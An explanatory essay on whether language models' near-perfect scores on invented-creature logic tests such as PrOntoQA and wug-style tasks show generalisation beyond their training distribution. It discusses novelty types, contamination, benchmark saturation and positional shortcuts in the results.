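# Whether a near-ceiling score on fictional-creature reasoning tasks shows that a model generalises beyond its training distribution

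## What is a fictional-creature reasoning task, and what would "beyond the training distribution" mean?

A fictional-creature reasoning task is a test question about an animal that somebody has made up. It consists of a few statements about the animal and a question whose answer follows from them. Here is a small one:

> Every wumpus is a yumpus. No yumpus is hot. Max is a wumpus. Is Max hot?

Suppose every wumpus is a yumpus, no yumpus is hot, and Max is a wumpus. Is Max hot? The answer is no, because Max is a yumpus. Researchers put such questions to large language models (programs like ChatGPT or Claude, which learn to produce text from an enormous amount of existing text) because wumpuses don't exist, so the answer can't be looked up. Asked whether a cat is warm-blooded, a model might simply repeat what thousands of web pages say. The best models now get almost all of the simpler items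 right, and people sometimes conclude that these models reason beyond the data they learned from. Whether that follows depends on what exactly is new in these questions.

Most of the vocabulary fits on this one item. "Wumpus" and "yumpus" are nonce words, made-up words with no established meaning. The first two sentences are a tiny fictional ontology: an invented set of categories and the rules linking them. Max fails to be hot because yumpuses in general fail to be hot, and concluding that a thing has a property because its category has it is property inheritance. Each single step of deduction is a hop, and this item takes two. If a model writes out its steps before answering, that text is its chain of thought. Take away the subject matter and what remains is the form:

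> Every A is a B. No B is C. x is an A. Is x C?

Cats, mammals and cold-bloodedness fit into those slots just as well as wumpuses do.

### Wugs, merds and binnes

This kind of test is much older than language models. In *The Child's Learning of English Morphology* (1958), Jean Berko tested whether young children know rules of grammar or only remember individual words. A child who says "witches" may have memorised it, so Berko showed children a drawing of a bird-like animal, told them it was a wug, then showed them two and had them finish a sentence that needed the plural. Of the children, who were between four and seven, 91% said "wugs". They were very unlikely to be repeating a word they had heard, because "wug" was invented.

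The famous success did not extend to every plural ending. "Tass" rhymes with "glass" and takes the same plural ending, but while 91% of the children could produce "glasses", only 36% could produce "tasses", and only 28% could produce the plural of "niz". These words were as new to the children as "wug". The children had a rule for the ending "wug" takes, but most could not yet apply the other ending to new words.

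Berko also noticed that "wug" is an easy item. English does not allow a "g" and a hissing "s" together at the end of a word, so a child who knows only that the plural ends in an "s" or "z" sound will automatically say the correct "z". After "kra" both sounds are possible, so the child has to choose, and the score on that item was 79%. The sound restriction in "wug" is therefore a shortcut, meaning a cue that gives the right answer without the inference the tester wants to measure.

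Hawkins, Pea and colleagues (1984), in *Merds That Laugh Don't Like Mushrooms*, extended the method to deduction. They gave 24 short syllogisms to 40 children aged four and five. Eight were about invented creatures: merds laugh when they are happy, and animals that laugh don't like mushrooms, so do merds like mushrooms? Another eight agreed with what children know about the world, and the other eight contradicted it, with examples such as birds that have wheels.

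The order of the problems mattered a great deal. Children who began with the invented creatures got 7.5 of those eight problems right on average. The other three groups, who got these problems later or mixed in with the rest, averaged between 4.4 and 5.7, which was no better than chance. Every group averaged more than seven of eight on the believable problems and fewer than two on the contradictory ones, although the forms were the same. This is a very large content effect, which is a change in accuracy caused by what a problem is about rather than by its form.

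The invented creatures were meant to keep out practical knowledge, and they mostly did, but some still got in. Children outside the group that began with creatures seldom justified an answer by pointing to the premises. They did so only 16 times on the creature problems, and 12 of those were on the two problems about godes, which have skinny legs and so can't dance, and daggles, whose ugly toes stop them jumping. Although godes are invented, the connection between skinny legs and bad dancing is familiar from real life. Hawkins and colleagues noticed this only afterwards and offer it as speculation. It seems right, and it applies to any test that gives an invented animal a believable body.

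An early version of the idea for language models was Fantasy Reasoning, a task in BIG-bench, a large public suite of tests. Another BIG-bench task, Invented Words, is a better illustration because *ThinkSum* (Ozturkler, Wang and colleagues, 2022) analyses it in detail. In the paper's example, the prompt defines "binne" as any four-legged animal with fur and "bam" as a basic sort of house, and the model must choose whether a binne bam is a place for people, animals, birds or researchers. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, scored 29% with no worked examples in the prompt and between 14% and 21% with one to three. Random guessing among the four options would score 25%.

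To fix this, they had the model list things that fit each definition (cat, mink, ferret; hut, cabin, cottage), replaced the invented words in the sentence with those words, and averaged the resulting probabilities. Accuracy rose to 64%, and to 71% with a later version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. These scores aren't evidence about current models, but the method is still relevant because once a prompt defines "binne", a solver can replace it with familiar words and answer a question about cats in cottages instead.

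### The argument

Written out, the reasoning from a high score to a strong conclusion goes like this:

1. The creature does not occur in the model's training data.
2. So the model cannot have recalled the answer.
3. The model answers correctly.
4. So the model generalises beyond its training distribution.

In practice, step 3 rests on many items and, for leading models on the simpler tests, on a near-ceiling score, which is so close to the maximum that the test hardly distinguishes stronger models from weaker ones. The makers of these tests tend to draw more careful conclusions than step 4. Saparov and He built PrOntoQA, the best-known test of this type, and concluded in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (2022) that a model could reason "even when there is nothing to retrieve from". This conclusion contrasts reasoning with retrieval and doesn't mention a distribution.

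Recall means producing an answer because the answer, or a close copy of the item, was in the training data. If nobody has ever written about wumpuses, a model can't recall a sentence about how hot they are, so step 2 holds for the fact about Max.

Now suppose the training text contains ten thousand puzzles of the form "Every A is a B. No B is C. x is an A. Is x C?", about cats, Greeks, triangles and tax codes, and the answer is always "no". A system could learn to check that the names match in the right places and then write "no". It would answer the question about Max correctly without knowing anything about wumpuses, because any noun fits the form. It would not be recalling a fact about Max, but it would have seen everything in the problem except the nouns thousands of times. Step 2 therefore rules out recall of a fact, but it does not rule out familiarity with the form.

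So step 4 needs a further premise, something like "a problem about a new creature lies outside the training distribution", which is no longer obvious once stated. One can reply that filling a familiar form with new content is already generalisation. That is disputed, but the dispute is about what generalisation is, and either answer leaves open whether the problem lies outside the training distribution.

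### Data and distribution

A model's training data are a finite collection of text. Its training distribution is the range of text and tasks it learned from, together with how often each kind occurs. If P(x) is how often items like x occur in training and Q(x) is how often they occur in the test, then a distribution shift is any difference between P and Q.

An example can be absent from the training data and still fall within the training distribution. The sum 48,317 + 20,964 may well appear on no web page, but it is an ordinary case of adding two five-digit numbers. The standard way to evaluate a machine-learning system depends on this difference. Engineers split a collection of examples at random, train the system on one part and test it on the other. The test examples are new to the system but come from the same distribution as the training examples, so good results show a useful kind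 of generalisation, to new cases from the same source. A random split therefore shows that step 1 of the argument, which concerns absence from the training data, does not establish step 4, which concerns the training distribution.

There is a second difficulty, which is that nearly everything is new if one looks at whole strings of text. Most sentences of twenty words have never occurred before. If "beyond the training distribution" meant only that this exact text was missing from training, then a model would leave its distribution every time somebody pasted in a fresh email. The phrase needs a respect in which the item is unusual. Let f(x) be some feature of an item: the nouns in it, its form, the number of hops. Then an item is out-of-distribution (OOD) in respect f when

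> P(f(x)) ≈ 0, while Q(f(x)) is not.

If f is the nouns of the opening item, P is close to zero, but there is no reason to think P is that low if f is the item's form. The same four sentences are therefore out of distribution in their nouns and in distribution in their form, so a claim that an item is OOD should specify in what respect.

The sign is ≈ rather than = because training data drawn from much of the internet includes a little of almost everything. Many of the shifts that matter are therefore from common to rare, and rarity itself can affect performance. In *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025) repeated the wug test with six models in English, Spanish, Catalan and Greek. Four models reached 100% in Spanish. Catalan was the hardest language for the models, and overall the number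 of speakers predicted accuracy better than a measure of grammatical complexity did.

Speaker numbers are a rough proxy for the amount of training text, and four languages are a small sample. English also broke the pattern slightly by scoring below Spanish, perhaps because some of its items looked like words with irregular plurals. Still, the nouns were invented in all four languages, while the language around them differed, as presumably did the amount of it in the models' training data. Using an invented word therefore does not put the rest of the problem outside the training distribution.

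Contamination is the presence of test items, or very similar items, in the training data. Soft contamination is training on items that match a test item in content but not in wording, such as a puzzle which says that all wumpuses are yumpuses and that yumpuses are never hot, then asks whether Max is hot. Both make P larger than the tester believes, but soft contamination is harder to find because a search for matching strings will miss it.

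### Six kinds of novelty

Six candidates for the feature f cover most of what people mean when they call a reasoning problem new. Each has a variant of the opening item.

| What is new | Variant of the opening item | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Word | Every wumpus is a mammal. No mammal is cold-blooded. Max is a wumpus. Is Max cold-blooded? | No |
| Fact | Every cat on Elm Street is in the Blue Club. No member of the Blue Club is hot. Max is a cat on Elm Street. Is Max hot? | No |
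| Combination of known parts | Every wumpus is a yumpus. Every yumpus has three more legs than a normal cat. Max is a wumpus. How many legs does Max have? | Seven |
| Form | Every wumpus is a yumpus. No yumpus is hot. Max is hot. Is Max a wumpus? | No |
| Rule system | In this world every creature has the opposite temperature to the one listed for its kind. Every wumpus is a yumpus. The list has yumpuses down as not hot. Max is a wumpus. Is Max hot? | Yes |
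| Greater length | Every wumpus is a yumpus. Every yumpus is a zumpus. (Seventeen more categories follow in the same way.) Nothing in the last category is hot. Max is a wumpus. Is Max hot? | No |

New words and new facts usually appear together, so they are easy to confuse. In the first row, only the word is new. The fact that mammals are not cold-blooded is already familiar, and it supplies half the reasoning. In the second row, every word is ordinary, but the facts exist only in the puzzle. The Elm Street version blocks recall about as well as the wumpus version does, which suggests that a model can't recall the answer because nobody has written it down, not because the word is strange.

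A fact can also be new because it contradicts the real world, as in "every cat is a reptile". Saparov and He separate these cases, using categories that agree with the real world, conflict with it, or are fictional and do neither. A conflicting fact is harder to reason from than a missing one, because the solver's existing knowledge suggests the wrong answer. In the 1984 study, preschoolers given conflicting facts nearly always answered from what they already knew.

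New combinations of known parts are hard to identify because it is unclear what counts as a part. Inheriting a property and adding three to four are both common, and a question that needs both, about an animal nobody has seen, is less so. But every problem is a combination of known parts if the parts are small enough, and almost none is if the parts are whole problems. Anyone who makes a claim about new combinations therefore has to list the parts.

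The variant in the fourth row runs the deduction backwards: Max is hot, so Max is not a yumpus, so Max is not a wumpus. This form would be new to a model trained only on forward chains, but not to one trained on a large part of the web, since logic textbooks are full of it. It is hard to write a short inference and be confident that its form is absent from a commercial model's training data.

A test can keep the words and steps easy but change the rules, so that different conclusions follow. *Absurd World* (2026), a recent example, breaks a real-world scenario into symbols, actions and rules, then swaps the symbols' roles or inverts the rules. The problem can still be solved by simple counting or bookkeeping, so a failure is more likely to come from applying real-world rules instead of the stated ones than from difficulty with the arithmetic.

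A model can already have seen a fictional world's rules in training, though. The counterfactual reasoning task in *KOR-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of reasoning tasks intended to be independent of background knowledge, uses fictional worlds that include those of Pokémon, *The Lord of the Rings* and *World of Warcraft*. Fans have documented these worlds in great detail, and a model's training data may well cover the habits of a Pokémon better than those of most real beetles. A test that uses such a world has to change its rules or add new ones before those rules can count as unfamiliar.

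Greater length is the easiest of the six to produce and measure. The variant in the last row takes twenty hops instead of the opening item's two, but it uses only the kinds of hop found in the opening item. A person who understands the opening item can solve the longer one by working through it patiently on paper.

By this list, the opening item is new in its words and facts, but perhaps in nothing else. A near-ceiling score on items like it is direct evidence about how well a model generalises to new words and facts. Concluding that the model also generalises to new forms, rules or lengths requires a separate reason.

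### How new is the creature itself?

Even the word itself is only partly new to a language model. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are common words and word fragments from a fixed vocabulary, so "wumpus" might become something like "w", "ump" and "us". Each fragment appears many times in the training data, and only the sequence is unusual.

Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues (2025) concede that the words in their test, *WUGNECTIVES* (wug, dax, fep, gek and blicket), are difficult to regard as truly novel, because the pieces of these words are in the models' vocabulary. One could add brand-new tokens, but a model would have no learned meaning for them until it was trained on them in context, and that training would remove the novelty. The researchers instead rotated the words through the items, so that a model with a preference for "dax" would gain no advantage.

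Some of their longer coinages are easy to categorise. Wugsville and Daxburgh are plainly places, and Wugfest is plainly an event. Pantelidou and colleagues went further and made their nonce words by changing the first consonant of real ones, which gave them "bocket", "capkin", "rospital" and "mucumber". Anyone who knows the plural of "cucumber" can easily form the plural of "mucumber". Some of the human participants recognised the real word behind "fomputer" and answered "computer".

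Nonce words can still serve a purpose. Brubaker and colleagues use them to test whether a model can learn about an unknown thing from a connecting word. "Because I love leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes" implies that wugs are leafy vegetables. "Although I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes" implies the same thing, less directly. They tested 17 open models of at most 14 billion parameters, which is small by present standards. Every model performed at chance on "although" and similar words.

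When the experimenters used real things such as mangos and kale instead, so that the right answer agreed with common knowledge, scores generally rose and larger models did better than smaller ones. With the nonce words, size had made no clear difference. So a wug is unfamiliar enough to keep models from relying on world knowledge, as the experimenters intended, even though its spelling is made of familiar pieces.

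Invented creatures also tend to resemble real animals. *AlienBench* (Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, 2026) describes a 1994 study in which the psychologist Thomas Ward asked people to imagine creatures from another planet. Most of the creatures shared typical features of Earth animals, such as two matching sides, legs and a central nervous system. Both college students and professional science-fiction writers produced such creatures, and *The role of graded category structure in imaginative thought* (Ward and Patterson, 2002) reports the same tendency in design engineers. When people are asked for something new of a known kind, they mostly rearrange the examples they already have. Test writers probably do the same, and a model can treat an invented beast with fur and six legs as a mammal for most inferences.

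Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen adapted Ward's task to language models. They asked ten models to describe alien creatures, 30 times under each of six prompts, and had three other models judge ten features of every description, such as locomotion, symmetry and metabolism. A feature earns a point only if it differs in kind from the usual Earth version. For example, a creature that rolls earns a point for locomotion, but one that walks on six legs does not. With the plainest prompt, 100 human participants averaged 1.93 out of 10, and the models ranged from 2.16 (GPT-6 Luna) to 6.88 (Ministral 3).

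This does not establish that models go further beyond the familiar than people do, because longer descriptions have more chances to score and the humans were crowd workers with good reason to be brief. Scores also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Every model scored above 8.6 when told to make the creature as different from Earth life as possible, but GPT-6 Luna scored 0.34 when the prompt set the creature on a planet with ten times Earth's gravity.

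A deeper problem is that the points measure distance from Earth animals, while the argument depends on distance from the training data. Those data surely include decades of science fiction about crystalline, gaseous and hive-minded beings, so a creature can be unlike any Earth animal and still resemble ones in the training data. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen make the same point and add that Ward's own task was probably in the training data too.

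The wumpus avoids this problem because it has only the properties that the premises state, with no fur, legs or habitat familiar from training. This makes it a much cleaner test than an alien with a metabolism or a gode with skinny legs. When a model answers the question about Max correctly, it has had almost nothing to work with except the form of the argument.

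## How does the best-known test work, and how did scores reach the ceiling?

Saparov and He built the test PrOntoQA, short for "Proof and Ontology-Generated Question-Answering". It is a program that generates as many new questions as researchers need, with the correct proof for each, so they can mark a model's reasoning as well as its answer.

### Writing a question

The program starts with an unbranched chain of three to ten categories. Each category belongs to the next one up and may also have a property, such as being brown or not being hot.

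Next the program draws a proof from the chain. It picks a category at random, places a named individual in it, and walks up the chain one hop at a time until the proof has the length that the experimenter chose. In one of the paper's examples, Alex is a zumpus and the proof takes five hops:

> zumpus → tumpus → wumpus → impus → dumpus → not hot

Every hop uses the same rule, modus ponens. If Alex is an F, and every F is a G, then Alex is a G. In symbols:

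> F(a), ∀x (F(x) → G(x)) ⊢ G(a)

A small grammar then converts the chain into English sentences, such as "Every impus is a dumpus", and the proof into a question, a worked solution and an answer. The program decides at random whether the question states the conclusion or its opposite, so guessing gives the right answer 50% of the time. In this example, the model has to say whether "Alex is hot" is true or false, and the answer is "false".

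So far, a solver can answer the question with a shortcut. Only one sentence mentions "hot", so the solver can check whether that sentence also contains "not" and ignore the rest. When Saparov and He left this shortcut in, the best model they tested got almost every answer right. They therefore had the program add a distractor, a sentence that gives the opposite property to a category outside the chain. In Alex's case the distractor is "Every yumpus is hot", so the solver now has to work out whether Alex is a dumpus or a yumpus.

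This doesn't remove every shortcut. In both of the five-hop examples that Saparov and He print in full, the distractor's category appears in no other sentence. A solver could discard the sentence about yumpuses because they come up only once, then take the answer from the other sentence about heat without following the chain. The models of 2022 evidently didn't use this trick, or they would have done much better on long proofs. If a model gets every answer right, we can't tell from the answers alone whether it uses the trick.

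### Marking a proof

The worked solutions use only a few sentence patterns, so a program can translate a model's written steps back into logic and check them one at a time. Suppose that Fae is a cat, all cats are carnivores, all carnivores are mammals and no carnivore is herbivorous. The task is to show that Fae is not herbivorous. Saparov and He sort every step in three ways:

| Quality | Meaning | A step that lacks it |
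|---|---|---|
| Validity | The step follows from what came before | "Every carnivore is a cat" |
| Atomicity | The step applies the rule exactly once | "Fae is a mammal", straight after "Fae is a cat" |
| Utility | The step stays on the path to the conclusion | "Fae is a mammal", after "Fae is a carnivore" |

Saparov and He call a step strictly valid if it needs only modus ponens, and broadly valid if it follows from the given statements but needs some other rule. "Cats are mammals" is broadly valid. It follows from two of the general statements, but modus ponens alone can't combine them because it has to be applied to an individual such as Fae.

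A proof counts as correct if an unbroken path of steps leads from the premises to the conclusion, even if it also contains steps off that path. The strictest score requires every step on the path to be strictly valid and atomic, while the most lenient accepts skipped steps and broadly valid ones. Across the experiments, the share of correct answers followed the most lenient score much more closely than the strictest one.

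Saparov and He took this as a sign that the answer alone is a suitable measure of reasoning. That seems fair for models that write out their steps, as theirs did, but it is less clear for models that reply with a single word. Some of the later scores come from such replies.

### The results of 2022

Saparov and He tested six OpenAI models from the GPT-3 family. They varied the number of hops (one, three or five), the order of the sentences, and whether the ontology was fictional, true or false. The false ontologies shuffle real categories, producing statements such as "All mammals are cats". They ran 48 experiments with 400 items each, and every prompt included eight solved examples before the question.

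Only one model, text-davinci-002, did better than chance. Saparov and He describe it as the largest, but size can't be the whole explanation, because its predecessor, text-davinci-001, failed. They could not establish why it failed. The rest of their analysis covers only text-davinci-002.

The model was quite accurate on problems with one or three hops. True ontologies were the easiest, and accuracy on them did not fall between three hops and five, because the model could skip steps by using facts it had learned about real animals. Accuracy was lower with fictional ontologies and slightly lower still with false ones.

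The model also did better on long proofs when the sentences came in the order the proof needs them. When they came in reverse, only 54.5% of its five-hop proofs about fictional creatures were correct. Saparov and He describe this as chance, but the figure counts correct proofs, and a guesser would hardly ever write a correct five-hop proof. It would be close to chance if it counted true-or-false answers.

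In the five-hop fictional experiments, 93.2% of individual steps were strictly valid. This figure is approximate because the published shares for the different kinds of step add up to slightly more than 100%. The usual problem was choosing between valid steps.

In the example about Alex, the model correctly got as far as "Alex is a dumpus". Two sentences then apply: dumpuses are not hot, and dumpuses are vumpuses. The first settles the question, but the model used the second and continued to the top of the chain, where the rules run out. It then made up a rule, that numpuses are jompuses, which took it back to the bottom of the chain and round to "Alex is a zumpus" again. It finally concluded that Alex is feisty and answered "True".

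Saparov and He call this a weakness in proof planning. In the incorrect proofs, the first mistake was most often a valid step that didn't help reach the conclusion. They tried two remedies, each on 100 five-hop items, but neither made a real difference. Sampling 40 proofs for each item and keeping the one with the most support gave 56%, and showing the model examples of a search that backs out of dead ends gave 55%. In the wrong cases they inspected, the model assigned a higher probability to the incorrect proof than to the correct one.

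These results are the basis for the claim that a model can reason when it has nothing to retrieve. They support that claim for facts about zumpuses, but the prompt included eight solved questions from the same generator, so the model had examples of the problem's form regardless of what was in its training data.

Saparov and He warned that the model's reliance on real-world knowledge might be a problem in settings that the training data cover poorly. They also left open where the model's reasoning ability came from, and asked whether part of the training data teaches models to reason.

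### From 2023 to 2025

In *Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls*, McGinness and Baumgartner (2025) compared three leading models from December 2023 with three from August 2024. They used PrOntoQA's false ontologies, so their items were about real animals, not invented ones. In a typical item, sheep are felines and felines are snakes, and the model has to work out whether Alex the sheep is luminous. They used about 300 items for each prompt, split evenly between one, two and three hops. These proofs are shorter than those the best model of 2022 failed on.

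They tried six prompts. The simplest contained only the statements and the question. The most detailed taught the model a strategy from automated theorem proving, such as working bottom-up, which means starting from the known facts and applying rules until a result answers the question.

Given only the question, GPT-4 scored 83% in December 2023 and GPT-4o scored 93% the following August. The rise isn't clear evidence of better reasoning, because GPT-4 replied with fewer than two tokens on average, just "True" or "False", while GPT-4o wrote about 300. When the prompt gave bottom-up instructions, both scored 95%. With top-down instructions, which start from the question and work backwards, GPT-4 scored 99%.

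This is why the title says that reasoning had stalled. McGinness and Baumgartner attribute almost all of the improvement since GPT-4 to newer models writing out a chain of thought without being asked. They think the models did this because of either their training or hidden instructions added by the companies. The token counts fit this explanation but don't show which of the two was responsible.

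The stall did not last. By June 2025 the leading companies had released reasoning models, which they train to work through a problem at length before answering. McGinness and Baumgartner (2025), in *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?*, put three of these through the same kind of test. The scores from all three dates, rounded to whole percentages, are as follows:

| Model | Tested | Bare question | One worked example | Bottom-up instructions |
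|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | December 2023 | 47 | 66 | 69 |
| Gemini Pro | December 2023 | 48 | 74 | 72 |
| GPT-4 | December 2023 | 83 | 94 | 95 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | August 2024 | 73 | 92 | 98 |
| Claude 3 Opus | August 2024 | 83 | 85 | 97 |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 93 | 93 | 95 |
| DeepSeek R1 | June 2025 | 94 | 92 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 90 | 99 | 100 |
| o3 | June 2025 | 97 | 100 | 100 |

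Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.7% when given the question alone, 98.7% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, 99.3% with one worked example and 100% with bottom-up instructions. o3 scored only 91% when asked for step-by-step reasoning. It also scored 100% with bottom-up instructions, but on 123 completed items instead of 300.

In 2023, GPT-4 already scored within about a point of the maximum when given the right instructions. Much of the later rise on these short items therefore came from models needing less help to write out the steps. That explanation does not apply to the two weaker models of 2023, which scored no higher than 77% with any prompt.

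### Changing the names

By 2025 PrOntoQA was well known, and leading models could describe it. McGinness and Baumgartner had chosen it partly because it generates new questions, so a model is less likely to have seen the exact item before. But the code is public, and Saparov and He also put their data and model outputs online. A near-perfect score could therefore depend on familiarity with the test's vocabulary or published items.

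To check this, McGinness and Baumgartner replaced all the category names, properties and personal names in the generator with new ones, such as "angel" for "animal". Gemini 2.5 Pro then scored 99.3%, 100%, 99.7% and 100% on the same four prompts. If it had depended on the old names, it should have done worse, but it scored almost ten points higher on the bare question. The reason is unclear, though perhaps the new statements clashed less with what the model had learned in training about sheep and snakes.

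The check also included three small models. Phi-4 and Gemma 3 stayed at 99% or above, but Falcon3 10B fell from 99.7% to 93.0%, a significant drop that McGinness and Baumgartner count as a sign of contamination. The small models, however, only translated the English sentences into a standard notation, and a separate logic program called Z3 worked out the answer. Falcon3 therefore got worse at translating sentences with unfamiliar names, and its score can't be evidence about deduction either way.

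The check makes it very unlikely that Gemini's score came from memorised items or from associations between particular names. But the new questions kept the original sentence patterns, rule and range of one to three hops, so a model that had learned those from PrOntoQA-like text would have passed just as easily.

The released generator has only 17 category names. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) had to expand the list to 624 to build chains of up to 64 hops.

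### Saturation

In November 2026, Canoğlu and Qara reported newer scores on the fictional creatures themselves in *Prove What You Can*. They gave results for five models, most of them small, cheap versions, on 200 five-hop items. Four models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT-5 Nano, Grok 4.3 and Qwen 3.5 Flash) scored 100% when prompted to answer only "true" or "false". The fifth, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 76% with that prompt and 98% when prompted to reason first.

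A model can still reason when the prompt asks only for the answer. All four models with perfect scores had built-in reasoning switched on, so they could work through the chain before replying. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ran on its default setting and gained 22 points when asked to reason, which suggests that it had been doing less of this by itself. In 2023, a request for step-by-step reasoning similarly raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 47% to 65%.

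Canoğlu and Qara drew their 200 items from a set released with Logic-LM, a 2023 system that combines a language model with a logic solver. Models trained since then may have had those exact questions in their training data, so the perfect scores could reflect recall. A slightly lower score on newly generated items would be better evidence against recall than 100% on these.

Canoğlu and Qara call PrOntoQA saturated and use it only to check that their method doesn't hurt performance on an easy test. With the same answer-only prompt, the five models averaged 95.2% on PrOntoQA and 65.4% on the hard problems of ProverQA, another logic test. Those problems need proofs of six to nine steps and allow "uncertain" as a third answer.

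Models may reach the ceiling easily because the test contains so little logic. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, compare 33 reasoning tests, including their own, ProofGrid, in which models write, check and repair formal proofs. They classify PrOntoQA's logic as positive Horn logic, which here means rules of the form "if it is an F, it is a G", with no "or" and no genuine negation.

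Within the proof, "not hot" works like any other label, though it may look like negation. If dumpuses were blue instead of not hot, and the question were whether Alex is blue, the proof would take the same five hops. The only difference is that the solver must notice at the end that "not hot" makes "hot" false. Arkoudas and Batzoglou point out that a PrOntoQA proof requires only modus ponens. They rate the test's range of reasoning as low and its saturation as high, and list its maximum depth as five steps, compared with over a hundred for ProofGrid. They credit PrOntoQA with checking the reasoning by program, which only seven of the 33 tests do.

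Arkoudas and Batzoglou also distinguish two meanings of "saturated". In ceiling saturation, the best two or three models score around 95% or higher. In discriminative saturation, most models score above 90%. They argue that only discriminative saturation makes a test obsolete, because a test on which only a few models score near the top can still rank the rest.

PrOntoQA's short items had reached ceiling saturation by August 2024, when all three leading models scored between 95% and 98% with bottom-up instructions. Canoğlu and Qara's results suggest discriminative saturation on the five-hop items too, since even cheap models now get everything right. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score of 76% suggests that the test can still identify a model that answers too quickly, but it can hardly rank models that work through the steps.

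## Can a model answer correctly without reasoning from the premises?

PrOntoQA's distractors block one shortcut, but there are others, and some of them have nothing to do with logic. Another test from 2022 shows them well, because its items are so short that one can work out by hand what a given shortcut would answer. Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022), in *COMPS*, tested whether language models pass on the properties of real animals to invented ones. A typical item begins like this:

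> A wug is a beaver. A dax is a gorilla.

The model then has to conclude either that a wug has a flat tail or that a dax does. The premises don't mention tails, so it must already know that beavers have flat ones and gorillas have none. The only new information is the names and the fact that a wug is a beaver.

The model doesn't write an answer. A language model gives a probability to any continuation of a text, so Misra and colleagues compared the probability of the same few words after each creature's name. The model gets the item right if

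> log p("has a flat tail" | premises + "Therefore, a wug") > log p("has a flat tail" | premises + "Therefore, a dax")

and guessing gives 50%.

The item includes a gorilla to stop the model from answering by word association. If the item had only the wug, and the test compared "a wug is a beaver" with "a wug is a gorilla", the word "beaver" would make "flat tail" more likely whether or not the model had understood anything about wugs. Misra and colleagues found that 22 models averaged 68.9% on items with one creature and 67.1% on plain statements about real animals. When a model got the plain statement wrong, it still got the wug version right 41.3% of the time. In those cases, it can hardly have been applying what it knew about the real animal to the wug.

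When an item describes two creatures, both animals appear in both versions, so association no longer helps. Average accuracy fell to 59.2% when the irrelevant creature came first, and to 47.2% when it came between the relevant premise and the conclusion. In the second arrangement, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, scored only about 24%, roughly half the 50% expected from guessing, even counting only the items where it got the fact about the real animals right. It mostly assigned the property, such as a flat tail, to whichever creature was introduced last.

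### What each shortcut would answer

GPT-J's habit was easy to notice because it gave wrong answers, but it would have given correct ones if the beaver had always come last. The table shows the answers that four simple rules would give to four versions of the item, each written as a question about which creature has a flat tail.

| Premises | Right answer | First name | Last name | Always "wug" | Name next to "beaver" |
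|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wug is a beaver. A dax is a gorilla. | wug | wug | dax | wug | wug |
| A dax is a gorilla. A wug is a beaver. | wug | dax | wug | wug | wug |
| A dax is a beaver. A wug is a gorilla. | dax | dax | wug | wug | dax |
| A wug is a gorilla. A dax is a beaver. | dax | wug | dax | wug | dax |
| Score | | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

If a test contained only items like those in the first and third rows, a solver that always picks the first name would get everything right, even with balanced names, real animals and invented creatures. Its answers would be the same as those of a solver that follows the premises. Reversing the order of the sentences would reduce the first-name solver's score from 100% to zero.

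The last rule gives the correct answer on every version in the table. It comes close to the intended inference, because the premise places "wug" next to "beaver" to say that a wug is a beaver. But the rule ignores the verb, so a model using it would also conclude from "A wug is afraid of beavers" that wugs have flat tails.

### Examples that teach the wrong lesson

The models of 2022 may have done so badly because they had to answer without instructions or worked examples. Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald (2024), in *Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models*, tested this on 12 open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, all small and old by present standards. Eight were trained only to predict the next word. The other four were versions of these that their developers had trained further to follow instructions.

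Each model was given 256 test pairs, preceded by zero to six worked examples. The examples came from ten sets and shared no animals, properties or invented names with the test. Some prompts also had instructions, including one in which aliens have come to Earth with their own words for our animals and need help learning about them.

In one version of the examples, the right creature always came first, and in the other it always came last. A model that sees six examples of the first kind could learn to follow the premises or to pick the first name, because both rules fit all six. The researchers therefore used two sets of test items, one in which the order matched the examples and one in which it didn't. A model that follows the premises does equally well on both sets, while a model that has learned the position rule does well on the first and badly on the second.

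With no examples, the models averaged about 50%. In the original format, accuracy rose steadily with more examples until it roughly matched their accuracy on real animals. It could not be expected to go much higher, since a model that lacks a fact about beavers' tails can't use it to infer anything about a wug's. Most models improved on both sets, although Llama-2-13B and OLMo-7B sometimes chose answers by position when given no instructions.

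The researchers then replaced the conclusion with a question, "Which one of them has a flat tail?", and compared the probabilities of the two names. The premises and the right answer didn't change. GPT-2 XL, OPT-6.7B, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B now did far better when the order agreed with the examples than when it didn't, and some scores on the disagreeing set were below chance. Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B were also sometimes influenced by position, but stayed above chance overall.

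Misra and colleagues had expected this. The position rule is much easier to apply in the question format, where the model has to predict a name and one name always comes first. In the original format, it has to predict a property, which has no position in the premises. The models' success in the original format didn't carry over to the question format.

The four instruction-tuned models scored above chance in both formats. One of them, OLMo-7B-Instruct, tended to choose the first-named creature even after examples in which the right answer always came last, so it was neither following the premises consistently nor copying the pattern in the examples. Its average over both orders was still above chance, so such an average can hide a bias towards one position.

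### Do newer models still do this?

The 2024 method uses the models' probabilities, so the models couldn't work anything out in writing first. Current models usually can, and this seems to make a large difference. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested nine newer models in conversations about invented categories. Each turn adds a fact, and the model answers yes, no or unknown. Some of the added facts concern a different branch of the family tree and should change nothing, like the gorilla. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly changed its answer on 36% of these turns, but GPT-5.1 and Gemma-4-31B did so on fewer than 1%.

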